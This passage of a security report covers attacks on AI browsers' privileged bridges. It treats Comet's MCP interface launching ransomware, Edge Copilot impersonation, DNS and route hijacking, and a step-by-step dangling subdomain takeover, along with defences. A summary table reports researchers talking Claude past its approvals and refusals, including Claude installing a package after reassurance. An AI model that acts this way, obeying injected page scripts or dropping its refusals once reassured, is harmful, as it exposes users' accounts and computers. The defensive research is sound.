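In November 2025, the browser security company SquareX said it had run programs through Comet, which Hacktron had tried and failed to do three months earlier. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes an interface through which Comet's agent extension could start programs on the user's computer. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Some of those tools are programs on the user's computer, so a browser that supports them needs a way to start them. Ordinary browsers do not let web pages start local programs.

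To reach the agent extension, SquareX needed a script on a Perplexity page, which it injected using an imitation of Comet's analytics extension. Chromium derives an extension's identity from a public key. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* explains that the researchers could read the genuine extension's key in the browser's developer console and put it in the imitation. They then turned on developer mode, a setting for people who write extensions, and loaded the imitation by hand.

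According to eSecurity Planet's *Hidden Comet Browser API Allowed Dangerous Local Command Execution*, Comet silently replaced its own extension with the imitation and hid it from the extensions menu. The imitation inserted a script into a `perplexity.ai` page, and the script sent a command to the agent extension. The agent extension then used the MCP interface to start the WannaCry ransomware on the test computer.

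Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer called the report "entirely false" in a statement to TechRadar (*Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*). He pointed out that a person had to turn on developer mode and install the malicious extension. He also denied that Comet ran local commands without consent, saying that users set up local MCP tools themselves and choose the exact command to run, and that Comet asks them to confirm any further command.

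The companies also disagreed about the bug report. SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on 4 November and received no reply before publishing on 19 November. Perplexity told SecurityWeek (*SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*) that it had been unable to open the report and that SquareX had not answered its request for access.

SquareX replied that it had used the imitation to demonstrate the interface without breaking into Perplexity. It argued that a real attacker would more likely use XSS or intercept network traffic, which would require less from the user. It also said that Comet had never asked SquareX's researchers for permission, that they had not installed any local MCP tools, and that three outside researchers had repeated the attack.

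Perplexity updated Comet soon after the report appeared. Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control* reported that SquareX's demonstration now failed with the message "Local MCP is not enabled". Perplexity confirmed the change and said it had acted out of an "abundance of caution".

SquareX's demonstration required an unusual amount of help from the user, as Perplexity said. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security also said in Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security* that the attack had to clear "a significant bar". But this objection concerns how the script reached the Perplexity page. An XSS flaw like the one Hacktron found in August would have put a script there without developer mode.

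Whether Comet asked for consent matters more, because a script on a Perplexity page could not have started a program unnoticed if Comet always asked first. SquareX's account is specific on this point, and the error message after the update suggests that the interface had been on by default. But SquareX did not demonstrate the whole route from an XSS flaw to a running program, and it is the only source for the outside replications.

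### Powers reached and limits met

The table includes the later Claude tests because they show how the model's refusals held up. "Direct" means the script called a browser function without going through the model.

| Product and test | Power reached | Limits met |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, Hacktron, August 2025 | Direct: read Gmail; the test command also accepted local files. Through the agent: acted on websites | Attempts to run programs on the computer failed |
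| Comet's MCP interface, SquareX, November 2025 | Direct: started ransomware on a test computer | Researchers installed an imitation extension by hand; Perplexity says Comet required consent |
| Atlas, Pedhapati and sudi, 2025 | Direct: controlled tabs, searched history and captured a GitHub authorization code | No tool for reading page text; attempts to run code on other sites, start programs or launch the agent failed |
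| Claude in Chrome, Koi Security, reported December 2025 | Prompts: stole a Google access token | The model could refuse; no direct tool calls shown |
| Claude in Chrome, LayerX, reported April 2026 | Prompts: sent email, shared a Drive file and copied private code | Claude asked for approval and blocked some actions, but the researchers got around both |
| Claude Desktop through Dispatch, Weizman, reported May 2026 | Prompts: installed a package that started a program | Claude hesitated until reassured; the user had to have Dispatch turned on |

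## DNS hijacking and impersonation of the trusted site

An attacker who can make the browser connect to a server they control doesn't need a flaw in the vendor's page. That server can deliver a fake page under the vendor's domain name, or fetch the real page, add a script and pass it on.

An attacker can mislead one person or one office from nearby, for example on the same Wi-Fi network, or by controlling the victim's resolver, the server that looks up domain names for the user's computer. An attacker who changes the domain's own records misleads everyone who looks up the name. Those records depend on the registrar, the company through which the owner registered the domain, and on the name servers that answer queries about it. An attacker who runs a network can also hijack internet routes to draw in traffic meant for someone else's addresses. In all three cases, a browser that connects over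 https still requires a valid certificate, so the attack depends on getting one.

### Tampering near the victim

An attacker who runs a café's Wi-Fi can forge the DNS answer for `copilot.microsoft.com` and apply to a certificate authority for a certificate in that name. But the authority looks up the name from its own network, which the forged answers don't reach, so it finds Microsoft's server and rejects the application. If the attacker uses a certificate for another name or a self-signed one instead, Edge shows a warning.

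Users can often click past such warnings, but HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) prevents this. A site turns it on by sending a header with an expiry time. Until that time, the browser changes every http address on the site to https and doesn't let users bypass certificate errors. The site can extend the rule to all its subdomains. The header works only after one genuine visit, so browsers also have a built-in list of sites that have asked for HSTS from the start.

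In its CrossBarking test, Guardio changed Opera's DNS server setting, which put its researchers in much the same position as the café attacker. They could have sent the user to the wrong server, but changing the setting would not have given them a certificate for an https site.

SquareX told Help Net Security that real attackers might reach Comet by intercepting network traffic, but it had not demonstrated this. Comet's published allowlist entry allows only https pages, so an attacker would still need a valid certificate for a Perplexity host, which SquareX did not mention.

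The attack becomes easy if an allowlist includes plain http addresses. The café attacker waits until the browser requests any unencrypted page, redirects it to an http address under the vendor's domain, and forges the DNS answer for that address. Because http requires no certificate, the attacker's page can use the bridge. The Hangouts extension had such an entry in 2013. HSTS on all subdomains would still block the attack, because the browser would switch to https before connecting. But the agent's security would depend on a header that the website's staff might change without considering the browser.

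An extra root certificate also removes the protection. A browser accepts a site's certificate if it traces back to a root certificate on the browser's trusted list. Anyone who adds their own root to that list can issue certificates that the browser will accept for any site. These certificates cause no error, so HSTS does not block the connection.

Malware can install a root certificate, though malware with that much control usually has simpler ways to operate the browser. Workplaces are probably the more important case. Many companies install a root on their employees' computers so that a security appliance can decrypt and inspect web traffic. An intruder who took over the appliance could add a script to the Copilot or Perplexity page on every computer behind it. This is an inference from how root certificates work, not a test result.

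### The Edge impersonation test

Yashar and Shelev tested what an impostor site can do after Edge has accepted it. They created what they call an "XSS-like scenario" by "spoofing/AiTM-ing" the Copilot domain. AiTM stands for adversary in the middle, an attacker positioned between the browser and the real site. Once Edge had loaded their code in the Copilot sidebar, the code could send requests to the browser as Microsoft's own page does.

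The script called the tool `Edge.Context.GetDocumentBody`, which returns the content of the page the user is viewing. Repeating the call every few milliseconds lets an attacker follow the user from page to page almost in real time. The researchers had planted sensitive data in the private GitHub repository, and their script sent it to their server. A screenshot also shows them capturing a `web.config` file, which holds settings for a Microsoft web server and in this case included login credentials.

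The tool reads only the page in view, so an attacker using it alone would have to wait for the user to open something valuable. Yashar and Shelev had separately used the same origin to make Edge navigate to a site of their choice. An attacker could presumably combine the two tools to pick a page and then read it, but the researchers don't report trying this.

They also don't explain how their server passed the certificate check. On a test computer, they could have installed their own root certificate or started the browser with certificate errors switched off. An outside attacker would already need some control of the victim's machine to do either.

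The test therefore proves that Edge gave page contents to any code it accepted as coming from `copilot.microsoft.com`, but not that an outsider could have made Edge accept that code.

### Taking over the domain's records

Someone who controls a domain's DNS records can get a genuine certificate for it without the certificate authority breaking any rules. The most common check, domain validation, tests only whether the applicant controls the domain name. The authority gives the applicant a random value to publish in a DNS record or in a file on the site, then looks for it. If an attacker has replaced the domain's name servers, the authority's lookup goes to the attacker, who has published the value. An automated authority then issues the certificate within seconds. After that, the connection passes the browser's checks, and HSTS doesn't help.

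*A study of three hijackings of domain names* (2018), from Afnic, the registry that runs France's `.fr` domain, describes how thieves hijacked the domain of the cryptocurrency site BlackWallet and got their own certificate for it. The genuine site had a certificate for `www.blackwallet.co`, while the thieves' certificate came from a different authority and covered every subdomain. Afnic concluded that getting a certificate is easy once you control a domain.

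A more recent case began the same way. On 14 April 2026, an attacker took over `cow.fi`, the domain of the cryptocurrency exchange CoW Swap. According to Domain Name Wire (2026), the attacker posed as a senior contributor to the project and sent forged identity documents to Traficom, the Finnish authority that runs the `.fi` registry. Traficom opened a dispute with the registrar, Gandi. CoW Swap's organisation says that Gandi never answered and that the attacker got the domain as a result.

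The attacker kept control for about four and a half hours and used a copy of the site to trick visitors into signing away their funds. CoW DAO's *CIP-86* (2026), a proposal to compensate the victims, estimated the loss at 1.2 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The newsletter web3secnews reported in *The .fi Files* that somebody obtained a new certificate for the domain that day. The newsletter's author sells a domain-monitoring product, but the detail fits how these attacks normally work.

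The CoW Swap hijack targeted a cryptocurrency site and involved no AI browser. Visitors generally had to approve something on the fake page before they lost money. Hacktron found in 2025 that a script on a Perplexity page in Comet could open and read Gmail without any approval. A hijack of similar length against a chat site that people keep open all day could therefore reach a large share of its users.

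A wildcard in the allowlist would make a DNS hijack harder to notice. In a hypothetical attack on Comet, someone who controlled the records for `perplexity.ai` could leave the main site alone and create a new subdomain, without needing an abandoned one to claim. They could get a certificate for it and send victims a link. Comet's published allowlist entry would admit the page, and Perplexity's staff would see no outage. In Edge, the attacker would have to replace `copilot.microsoft.com` itself.

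### Hijacking internet routes

Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver traffic to. Other networks largely accept these announcements without checking them, so a network can announce addresses that belong to someone else and receive some of the traffic meant for those addresses.

*June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025) reports that TNS-Plus, a network provider in Kazakhstan, announced routes without authorisation to the addresses of several root servers, the servers at the top of the DNS. For about an hour and a half, some computers in the region sent their DNS queries to unauthorised servers.

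A hijacker who diverts only the victims' traffic faces the same certificate check as the café attacker, but one who diverts the certificate authority's traffic can obtain a certificate for the site. When the authority tries to fetch the random value from the real site, its request goes to the hijacker's server, which supplies the value. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for issuing certificates, cites two cases in *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) where this worked and let attackers impersonate https sites. Both were attacks on cryptocurrency services, KLAYswap and Celer Bridge.

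The ballot required certificate authorities to repeat their checks from several places on the internet. If a hijacker announces the same block of addresses as the real owner, each network picks one of the two routes, usually the nearer one. The hijacker may therefore capture traffic from the authority's main office but probably not from its checking points on other continents. If the results disagree, the authority does not issue the certificate.

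A hijacker can also announce a smaller block of addresses within the owner's block. Routers everywhere prefer the smaller block, so all the checking points may reach the same false server. RPKI, a system of signed statements about which network may announce which addresses, is a better defence against this, according to the ballot. The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, argued in *Preventing Internet Route Hijack with SIDRops Technology* (2025) that wider use of its routing-security tools would help prevent incidents like the one in June.

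Checking from many locations does not protect a domain whose records an attacker has changed at the registrar, because the certificate authority receives the attacker's answer at every location.

### Protecting the records and the certificate

A registry lock is the defence that most directly addresses the cause of the `cow.fi` theft. It requires the registry to confirm each change to a domain by hand before making it. CoW Swap added a lock after the attack, saying that it could not do so earlier through Amazon Route 53, where it had registered the domain. In October 2025, Domain Name Wire found locks on only 70% of top domains. It also raised the possibility that a registry that had accepted forged documents might be tricked into lifting a lock.

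With DNSSEC, a domain's owner digitally signs its DNS records, and the registry publishes a fingerprint of the owner's key in the DS record. A resolver that checks signatures discards any answer that doesn't match, so an attacker who replaces the name servers but lacks the key can't produce an answer the resolver will accept.

Four days after the CoW Swap theft, an attacker hijacked the domain of eth.limo, a web gateway to sites with blockchain-based names. The attacker impersonated an eth.limo team member to the registrar EasyDNS and changed the name servers at 02:23 US Eastern time on 18 April. EasyDNS reversed the change at 07:49. In its post-mortem, eth.limo (2026) says that resolvers that checked DNSSEC signatures returned an error instead of the attacker's address, and that it knew of no harm to users. It also searched the public certificate logs and concluded that the attacker had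 obtained no valid certificate.

A new rule may have kept the attacker from getting a certificate. Since 15 March 2026, the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required certificate authorities to check DNSSEC signatures on domains that have them. Birge-Lee (2026), in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack*, argued that before the rule even a moderately determined attacker could easily have found an authority that skipped this check. He drafted the original ballot, so he has an interest in its success, but he also had his team's research on how authorities behaved. He added that resolvers that didn't check signatures did follow the attacker's records, so their users were protected only by the attacker's lack of a certificate.

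The eth.limo hijacker could also have changed the DS record, "but he forgot", according to Bortzmeyer's *Hijacking of eth.limo* (2026). A registrar account usually gives access to both settings. In November 2025, thieves who hijacked the cryptocurrency exchanges Aerodrome and Velodrome did remove DNSSEC first, according to Incrypted's *Aerodrome and Velodrome Published Report on NameSilo Hack* (2025). Users lost about $700,000 by that account, and over $1 million according to the security company Halborn, which blamed an insider at the registrar. A site therefore needs a registry lock as well as DNSSEC to protect against attackers who gain access through the registrar.

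Domain owners also have reason to hesitate to use DNSSEC, since a signing error can take a site offline. On 5 May 2026, the registry for Germany's `.de` domain published faulty signatures. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley explain in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that resolvers checking the signatures had to reject the answers, which could have made millions of domains unreachable.

Domain owners can use a CAA record to list the certificate authorities allowed to issue certificates for their domain. Every authority must check for this record before issuing. By itself, the record does little against a registrar hijack, because an attacker who controls the DNS records can delete it. It is more useful when the attacker has hijacked a route to the web server but can't change the DNS, though the attacker can still apply to one of the listed authorities.

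An extended form of CAA closes that gap by specifying which customer account may request a certificate and which kind of check the authority must use. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) requires all authorities to obey these extra terms from 15 March 2027. The security company Red Sift reports that since February 2026 Chrome's policy has required support for them from authorities that use ACME, the standard protocol for automatic issuance.

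The main rules and their dates follow. The timetable for checks from several locations comes from SwissSign, a Swiss certificate authority, and the limits on how long certificates are valid come from the blog Unmitigated Risk.

| Rule for certificate authorities | In force | Attack it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Check the domain from at least two separate network locations | 15 September 2025, rising to three in March 2026, four in June 2026 and five in December 2026 | Route hijacks that affect part of the internet |
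| Check DNSSEC signatures where the domain has them | 15 March 2026 | Forged answers, and changes of name server that leave the DS record alone |
| Limit new certificates to 200 days | 15 March 2026, falling to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029 | Long use of a fraudulent certificate |
| Obey CAA limits on account and type of check | 15 March 2027 | Applications from an attacker's own account |

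The DNSSEC rule applies only to the certificate authority's main checking point. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC100* (2026) confirmed in August that DNSSEC checks are optional at the remote checking points.

### Noticing or refusing a fraudulent certificate

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. A company that watches the logs can spot a certificate it didn't request. The warning comes after the authority has issued the certificate, so it shortens an attack but doesn't prevent it. web3secnews argues that the new `cow.fi` certificate should have raised an alarm before any user saw the fake page.

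Monitoring the logs is difficult, even for a large internet company. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that an authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver without permission. The first dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until around the start of September 2025, when outsiders told it. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

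Edge accepted Fina's certificates because Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina's root, CyberInsider reported. Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not accept them. An AI browser's exposure thus depends partly on how many authorities its maker trusts, since any of them could mistakenly issue a certificate for the chat site.

With certificate pinning, the browser stores the keys it expects for a site and rejects any other certificate, even a valid one. Chrome once let any website set pins through a header, but Google dropped the feature after concluding that a site could too easily lock out its own visitors. Built-in pins are more practical for a company that makes both the browser and the site, and Google has long used them in Chrome for its own domains.

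An AI browser vendor could do the same for its chat page. If the browser accepted only keys that the vendor held, an attacker who took over the domain's DNS records and obtained a new certificate still could not impersonate the page. A looser pin, which accepts any certificate from one chosen authority, would not stop an attacker who got a certificate from that authority. The vendor would have to plan key changes around browser updates and could not freely move the site to an outside hosting company. Chromium also exempts locally installed roots from pinning so that workplaces can still inspect traffic. Yashar and Shelev mention no pins in the browsers they studied.

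### After the owner regains the domain

Correcting the records doesn't immediately return every user to the real site, because resolvers keep old answers until they expire. Two days after EasyDNS had repaired eth.limo's records, Bortzmeyer noted that the attacker's name servers at Cloudflare and Namecheap were still giving false answers. A resolver that had cached those servers could still have queried them.

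The attacker also keeps the certificate after the hijack ends. It stays valid for up to 200 days under the current limit, unless the certificate authority revokes it and browsers act on the revocation. The attacker must divert traffic again to use it, but a forged DNS answer on a café's Wi-Fi would be enough, because the browser's certificate check, which normally stops a nearby attacker, would pass.

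A browser that connects to an impostor with a valid certificate may also send it the user's session cookies for the real site. If the real site accepts those cookies from another computer, the attacker can sign in as the user even after the hijack ends. This could matter for products that accept instructions through the account, as Claude Desktop's Dispatch feature did.

The browser may also keep the attacker's code. A site sets how long browsers store its scripts, and an impostor can set this to a year. If a stored script has the same address as one the genuine page uses, the browser may later load the genuine page and run the attacker's script in it.

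A service worker can keep an attack going after a DNS hijack ends. Websites, like extensions, can install these background scripts, and they usually do so to make pages load faster or work offline. A site's worker can intercept requests for the site's pages and answer them itself. An attacker who controlled a trusted origin for a few minutes, with a valid certificate, could install a service worker that adds hostile code to the chat page on every later visit, even though the browser would show the right address and the server would be the real one.

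Browsers regularly check the real server for a new version of the worker. But if the vendor has no file at the address the attacker chose, the check fails and the old worker stays. To remove it, the vendor has to find the address and publish a harmless replacement there, or tell the browser to delete the site's stored data. A vendor that also makes the browser could delete the data through a browser update. Yashar and Shelev didn't test this persistence, so the claim that it applies to AI browsers is inferred from how service workers behave.

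### DNS rebinding

In DNS rebinding, the attacker instead uses a domain they already own, such as `attacker.com`. They serve a page from it, then change its DNS answer to an address inside the victim's network, such as the router's. The browser still treats the two as the same origin, so the attacker's page can read the router's responses. Rebinding doesn't give the page the vendor's domain name, so it doesn't get the page onto an allowlist. HTTPS also usually stops rebinding, because the router has no certificate for `attacker.com`. An attacker who has already reached a bridge may not need rebinding. Yashar and Shelev warn that Comet's page-reading tool might open devices on the local network directly, and they show an attempt to reach a router through the Comet chat.

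## Dangling subdomains and other hosts under the vendor's domain

An attacker can take over a dangling subdomain without changing its DNS records, because the vendor's own record already sends visitors to a location that anyone can claim. The hijackers of `cow.fi`, by contrast, had to deceive a registry before they could change the domain's DNS records.

### How a takeover works

Suppose the maker of an AI browser owns `vendor.example`, and its allowlist admits `https://*.vendor.example/*`.

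1. The events team rents web hosting for a conference and names the site `summit25`. The hosting company gives it the address `summit25.cloudhost.example`.
2. An administrator adds a CNAME record, which makes one domain name an alias for another. Visitors to `summit.vendor.example` now reach the conference site.
3. After the conference, the team cancels the hosting, which frees the name `summit25`. Nobody deletes the CNAME record.
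4. A stranger finds the record, opens an account with the same hosting company and registers `summit25`. Visitors to `summit.vendor.example` now reach the stranger's site.
5. The stranger applies for a certificate for `summit.vendor.example` and passes the certificate authority's check by placing the requested value on the site.
6. The stranger publishes a page containing a script and sends victims a link. The browser loads a valid https page under `vendor.example`, so the script can use the bridge.

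None of this requires a flaw in the vendor's code. DNSSEC doesn't help, because the vendor itself published and signed the record. A registry lock doesn't help either, since nobody changes the name servers.

Finding such records takes some work but no special access. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* that attackers can collect host names from certificate logs or databases of past DNS answers, then check whether the target each name points to still exists.

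In February 2025, criminals hijacked `ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov`, a subdomain of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It was an alias for a site on Microsoft's Azure cloud that the CDC had abandoned. Portal and Burton (2025), who traced the hijack for the DNS security company Infoblox, concluded in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor* that the attacker had only needed to open an Azure account and create a site with the old name. After the hijack, pages advertising pornographic videos appeared in search results under the CDC's domain.

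### What a stranger can claim

The conference site is one of several kinds of abandoned resource. A bridge like Comet's accepts only https pages, so an attacker needs a certificate as well as the ability to run a script.

| The record points to | How a stranger gets it | Script on an https page? |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud storage name | Registers the same name | Script yes, https not by default |
| A hosted page or web app | Registers the name, or adds the subdomain to their own account | Usually both |
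| A released IP address | Rents addresses until the right one comes up | Both |
| An expired domain | Buys the domain | Both |
| An abandoned name server | Takes control of that server, or of the zone it used to host | Both, on as many new hosts as they like |

With cloud storage, such as an Amazon S3 bucket, the stranger controls the files but not the web server that delivers them. Frieß and colleagues found that controlling the files is enough to run JavaScript. Setting up a certificate generally requires control of the server, although some providers let customers set one up in their dashboard.

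An attacker's control over a hosted page depends on the service. *Can I Take Your Subdomain?* (Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues, 2020) examined 26 hosting and service providers, including WordPress, Shopify and GitHub Pages. Customers could run scripts on 21 of them, 19 of which also supplied HTTPS. On some of the others, such as the monitoring service UptimeRobot, an attacker could change only the text.

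A stranger can sometimes claim a subdomain that the domain's owner never set up. A single DNS record can point every name under `events.vendor.example` at a hosting service, even if the owner uses only a few of them. If the service doesn't check who owns a name, another customer can add `anything.events.vendor.example` to their account. In 2020, Squarcina and colleagues found weaknesses in the ownership checks of 17 of the 21 services they could test. Some of those services have probably tightened their checks since.

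Cloud companies assign IP addresses at random, so an attacker can't choose the one in an old record. Frieß and colleagues found no IP address takeovers among the thousands of real hijacks they identified, and thought the method wasn't worth the effort when other resources could be claimed by typing a name. In November 2026, however, Intruder's *Taking over US Treasury subdomains for $3 each* described a program that rented addresses from Amazon 25 at a time, compared them with the DNS records of organisations that invite security testing, and released the ones that didn't match. In 48 hours it went through 450,000 addresses and captured 28 live subdomains for about $3 each, including five belonging to the US Treasury. Amazon then banned the account, but Intruder says the controls still have enough gaps to make the attack practical.

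Taking over a subdomain is simpler when it points to an expired domain. Microsoft's `marthastewart.msn.com` was an alias for `msnmarthastewartsweeps.com`, presumably the site of an old promotion. After the second domain lapsed, a spammer registered it and began sending email as MSN. Guardio reported the case, and Portal and Burton cite it. The buyer of such a domain runs the whole server and can normally get a certificate too.

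An abandoned name server gives an attacker the most control. A company can delegate part of its domain, such as everything under `labs.vendor.example`, to a separate name server. If that server's domain lapses, or somebody deletes the zone at the DNS host, whoever takes over the domain or zone can create any host in that part of the company's domain. *Welcome to Danglegeddon*, a 2026 report by Silent Push, which sells DNS data, calls this the worst and least common kind of dangling record. A wildcard such as `*.vendor.example` admits hosts at any depth, so it would admit every host the attacker created.

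Attackers can also add subdomains to a healthy domain if they get into the account where its owner edits DNS records. Security researchers call this domain shadowing. Infoblox's *Domain Shadowing* (2026) reported in October that criminals had shadowed government and school domains, using the domains' reputation to promote illegal gambling. Domain shadowing requires the same access as the domain theft in the CoW Swap case, but visitors to the main site would notice nothing.

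### How often it happens

Squarcina and colleagues collected subdomains of the 50,000 most popular sites in a March 2020 research ranking, using public sources such as certificate logs and search engines. They found about 26 million subdomains and followed each one's DNS records to see whether they ended at an expired domain or a cancelled service. An attacker could have taken over 1,520 of the subdomains, spread across 887 sites, including those of Harvard, CNN and Cisco. Cancelled services accounted for 83% of the cases and expired domains for the rest.

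Another 187,498 subdomains pointed to cloud addresses that appeared to be unused. The researchers inferred this from pings and port scans and didn't try to claim the addresses, so they counted these subdomains only as potentially vulnerable.

Sites with more subdomains were more often exposed. Among those with over 50,000, around 15% had at least one that a stranger could take.

While that study measured opportunities for hijacking, Frieß and colleagues looked for actual hijacks by monitoring subdomains that pointed to cloud platforms and comparing weekly copies of their pages. They began with 1.5 million subdomains in January 2020 and had 3.1 million after three years. They identified 20,904 hijacks, and 31% of Fortune 500 companies had suffered at least one. Attackers controlled more than a third of the hijacked subdomains for over 65 days.

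Portal and Burton call the group behind the CDC hijack Hazy Hawk. They found that since at least December 2023 it had taken over subdomains of dozens of major organisations, including Deloitte, the University of California, Berkeley, and the Australian health department. In April 2026, HEAL Security reported that the researcher Alex Shakhov had found scammers abusing hundreds of subdomains at 34 or more universities. Another researcher linked this abuse to Hazy Hawk.

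AI models have made dangling subdomains quicker to find. Silent Push's researchers used Claude Opus 5 to write scripts that matched the subdomains of about 12,500 domains, mostly of governments and large companies, against a public list of services that allow takeovers. They report finding 16,000 dangling subdomains and say they "automated the takeover" of 4,000. It isn't clear how many of the 4,000 they took over, because they describe four takeovers in detail and write elsewhere that they were "one button away" from doing it on a large scale. Their forecasts of damage to banking and defence go well beyond what four test pages can support. But it is credible that they had a working script within hours, because the method is old and the list is public.

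Most hijackers so far have wanted search traffic. Frieß and colleagues found that three quarters of the hijacked pages they collected were there to manipulate search rankings, largely for gambling sites. They found almost no malware. Portal and Burton thought it remarkable that Hazy Hawk used such hard-to-find hosts for advertising scams rather than espionage. An attacker who wanted to reach an AI browser's bridge would have to find a dangling record at one particular vendor instead of taking any that turned up.

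None of these campaigns involved an AI browser. Neither Yashar and Shelev nor the reports of XSS attacks on Comet, Atlas and Claude's extension describe anyone taking over an AI vendor's abandoned subdomain and using it to command a browser. This attack is inferred from how the wildcards work and has not been demonstrated, but it would probably succeed against any bridge with an entry like Comet's.

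### The arithmetic of a wildcard

The risk a wildcard adds grows with the number of hosts it admits. If each of n hosts has the same independent chance p of being captured in a year, the chance that at least one is captured is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 60 hosts with a 1% chance each, this is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If the rule names one exact host instead, the chance is 1%.

The 60 and the 1% are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 1%. Squarcina and colleagues could confirm that about one subdomain in 17,000 was open to takeover. At that rate, a domain with 60 hosts would have about a 0.35% chance of containing at least one vulnerable subdomain. If every cloud address that seemed unused was really available, about 0.7% of subdomains were open to takeover, and the chance for the same domain would be about 35%. Both rates measure what attackers could have claimed at one time, not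 the probability of capture over a year. They also average over careful and careless owners.

The risks aren't independent either. Suppose the 60 hosts are split evenly among three accounts, and an attacker captures either all the hosts in an account or none of them. Each host still has a 1% chance of capture, but the chance that at least one is captured drops to 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%. An attacker who succeeds then has 20 hosts, though one would have been enough to use the bridge.

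A vendor's housekeeping also affects all of its hosts, so the average risk per host can mislead. If half of all vendors clean up perfectly and have no risk from this source, while the other half run a 2% risk on each host, the average is 1% per host. But a careless vendor with 60 hosts has a 70% chance of at least one being taken over.

An attacker who takes over the whole domain through its registrar also controls `chat.vendor.example`, so allowlisting only that host doesn't reduce that risk. But a vendor probably monitors its chat site more closely than an old conference page, so assigning every host the same 1% risk understates the difference between the two kinds of allowlist entry.

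Ordinary websites have also had trouble with trusting their subdomains. A browser mechanism called CORS lets a site allow pages on other origins to read its data, and some sites allow this for all their own subdomains. Squarcina and colleagues found 27 sites where a subdomain open to takeover could have read data this way with the visitor's cookies attached.

### Hosts lent to suppliers

A vendor can let an outsider run code on a host covered by the wildcard, even if no subdomain has been hijacked. Companies often put a supplier's service on one of their own subdomains so that it looks like part of the site. The supplier then decides what code runs there, as Arkose Labs did on the CAPTCHA host exploited in ShadowPrompt.

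Fixing ShadowPrompt was more complicated because a supplier, Arkose Labs, also had to act. Koi Security told Anthropic about the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic fixed its extension on 15 January. Users with older versions were still exposed because the faulty file was still online and only Arkose could fix it. Arkose learned of the flaw on 3 February and fixed the file on 19 February, almost eight weeks after the first report.

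Perplexity's wildcard also covered subdomains running other companies' software. When Hacktron's researchers listed the subdomains of `perplexity.ai`, they found one running Discourse, a widely used forum program, and began looking for an unknown XSS flaw in it. They found an XSS flaw on the fellowship site first, so they didn't need the forum. If the Discourse search had succeeded, a bug in software Perplexity didn't write would have given attackers a way to reach its browser agent.

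Companies also lend out host names for advertising and analytics. Browsers and ad blockers restrict trackers on other companies' domains, so some companies run trackers from their own subdomains. *SST-Guard* (2026) studied 5,152 domains that used a server-side version of Google Analytics. Of these, 1,365 sent visitors to the analytics host through a CNAME record, and nearly all of those records pointed to another company's infrastructure. Most of the other domains used a direct address record, but 83% of those hosts were also on different infrastructure from the company's main website.

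A company that rents a server from Google still chooses the code that runs on it, so those figures don't count hosts under a supplier's control. They do show that domains routinely include names that depend on an outside account, and each of these can become a dangling subdomain when the account closes.

### Keeping the domain clean

A vendor has to find a forgotten DNS record before it can remove it. Shakhov blames the university hijacks on the fact that nothing prompts universities to check for these records. In a passage quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Why are top university websites serving porn?* (2026), he wrote, "There is no expiry date on a CNAME record". Nobody gets an alert when a record's target stops responding, and most universities have no full list of their subdomains.

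Ordinary security products don't solve this problem. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out that software protecting employees' computers can't detect an abandoned cloud service. Blocklists are also slow to help. When Frieß and colleagues checked the hijacked domains in their study against antivirus companies' lists, only 135 were flagged by any company.

An inventory should therefore start from DNS records and outside sources such as certificate logs, since staff may have forgotten the hosts that matter. A ping alone can miss many working sites. Of the hijacked domains in Frieß and colleagues' data, 72% answered a ping and 89% answered a web request. Someone else may already control a site that answers, so the vendor also needs to check what each host is serving.

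Getting people to act on the list can be harder than compiling it. *ドメイン名は“存命中”でも乗っ取られる* (Takahashi, 2026) describes this problem at the Japanese telecoms company NTT Docomo Business. Departments that had left records behind said they had been too busy, had left the matter to a contractor, or didn't know what a CNAME was. The security staff found it most persuasive to take over the company's own subdomain as a test, show the department the result, and offer to fix it together.

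When a project ends, Silent Push recommends deleting the DNS record before the cloud service, so that the record never points to something a stranger can claim. If the service is already gone but live pages still refer to the subdomain, the owner should reclaim the service's old name before removing the references and the record. Silent Push also suggests giving every record a named owner and a review date.

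After a real takeover, deleting the DNS record may not be enough, because a service worker left by the attacker could keep serving a page for `summit.vendor.example` after the name stops resolving. The vendor would do better to point the subdomain at its own server for a while and use that server to clear the site's stored data in the victim's browser. This is an untested inference, and the repair works only if the victim opens the address again.

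Hosting providers can prevent many takeovers even when customers forget to remove old DNS records. Azure can require a domain's owner to publish a specific DNS record before a customer can attach that domain to a site. Silent Push found about 5,000 dangling subdomains that it couldn't claim because of safeguards like this. Providers can also generate resource names at random or refuse to reissue names that customers have given up. Frieß and colleagues recommend both, and found no hijacked subdomains on Google Cloud, where customers couldn't choose their own resource names. None of these measures protects an expired domain, which anyone can buy.

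Certificate logs are more useful for detecting takeovers here than on most websites. Only 18% of the hijacked names in Frieß and colleagues' study had valid certificates, so an owner who watched the logs would have missed most of those takeovers. But an attacker needs a certificate to use an https-only bridge, and a new certificate normally appears in the logs. A vendor with a wildcard in its allowlist could treat any unexpected certificate under the domain as a possible attack on its browser, and turn off the bridge for that host until someone has explained the certificate.

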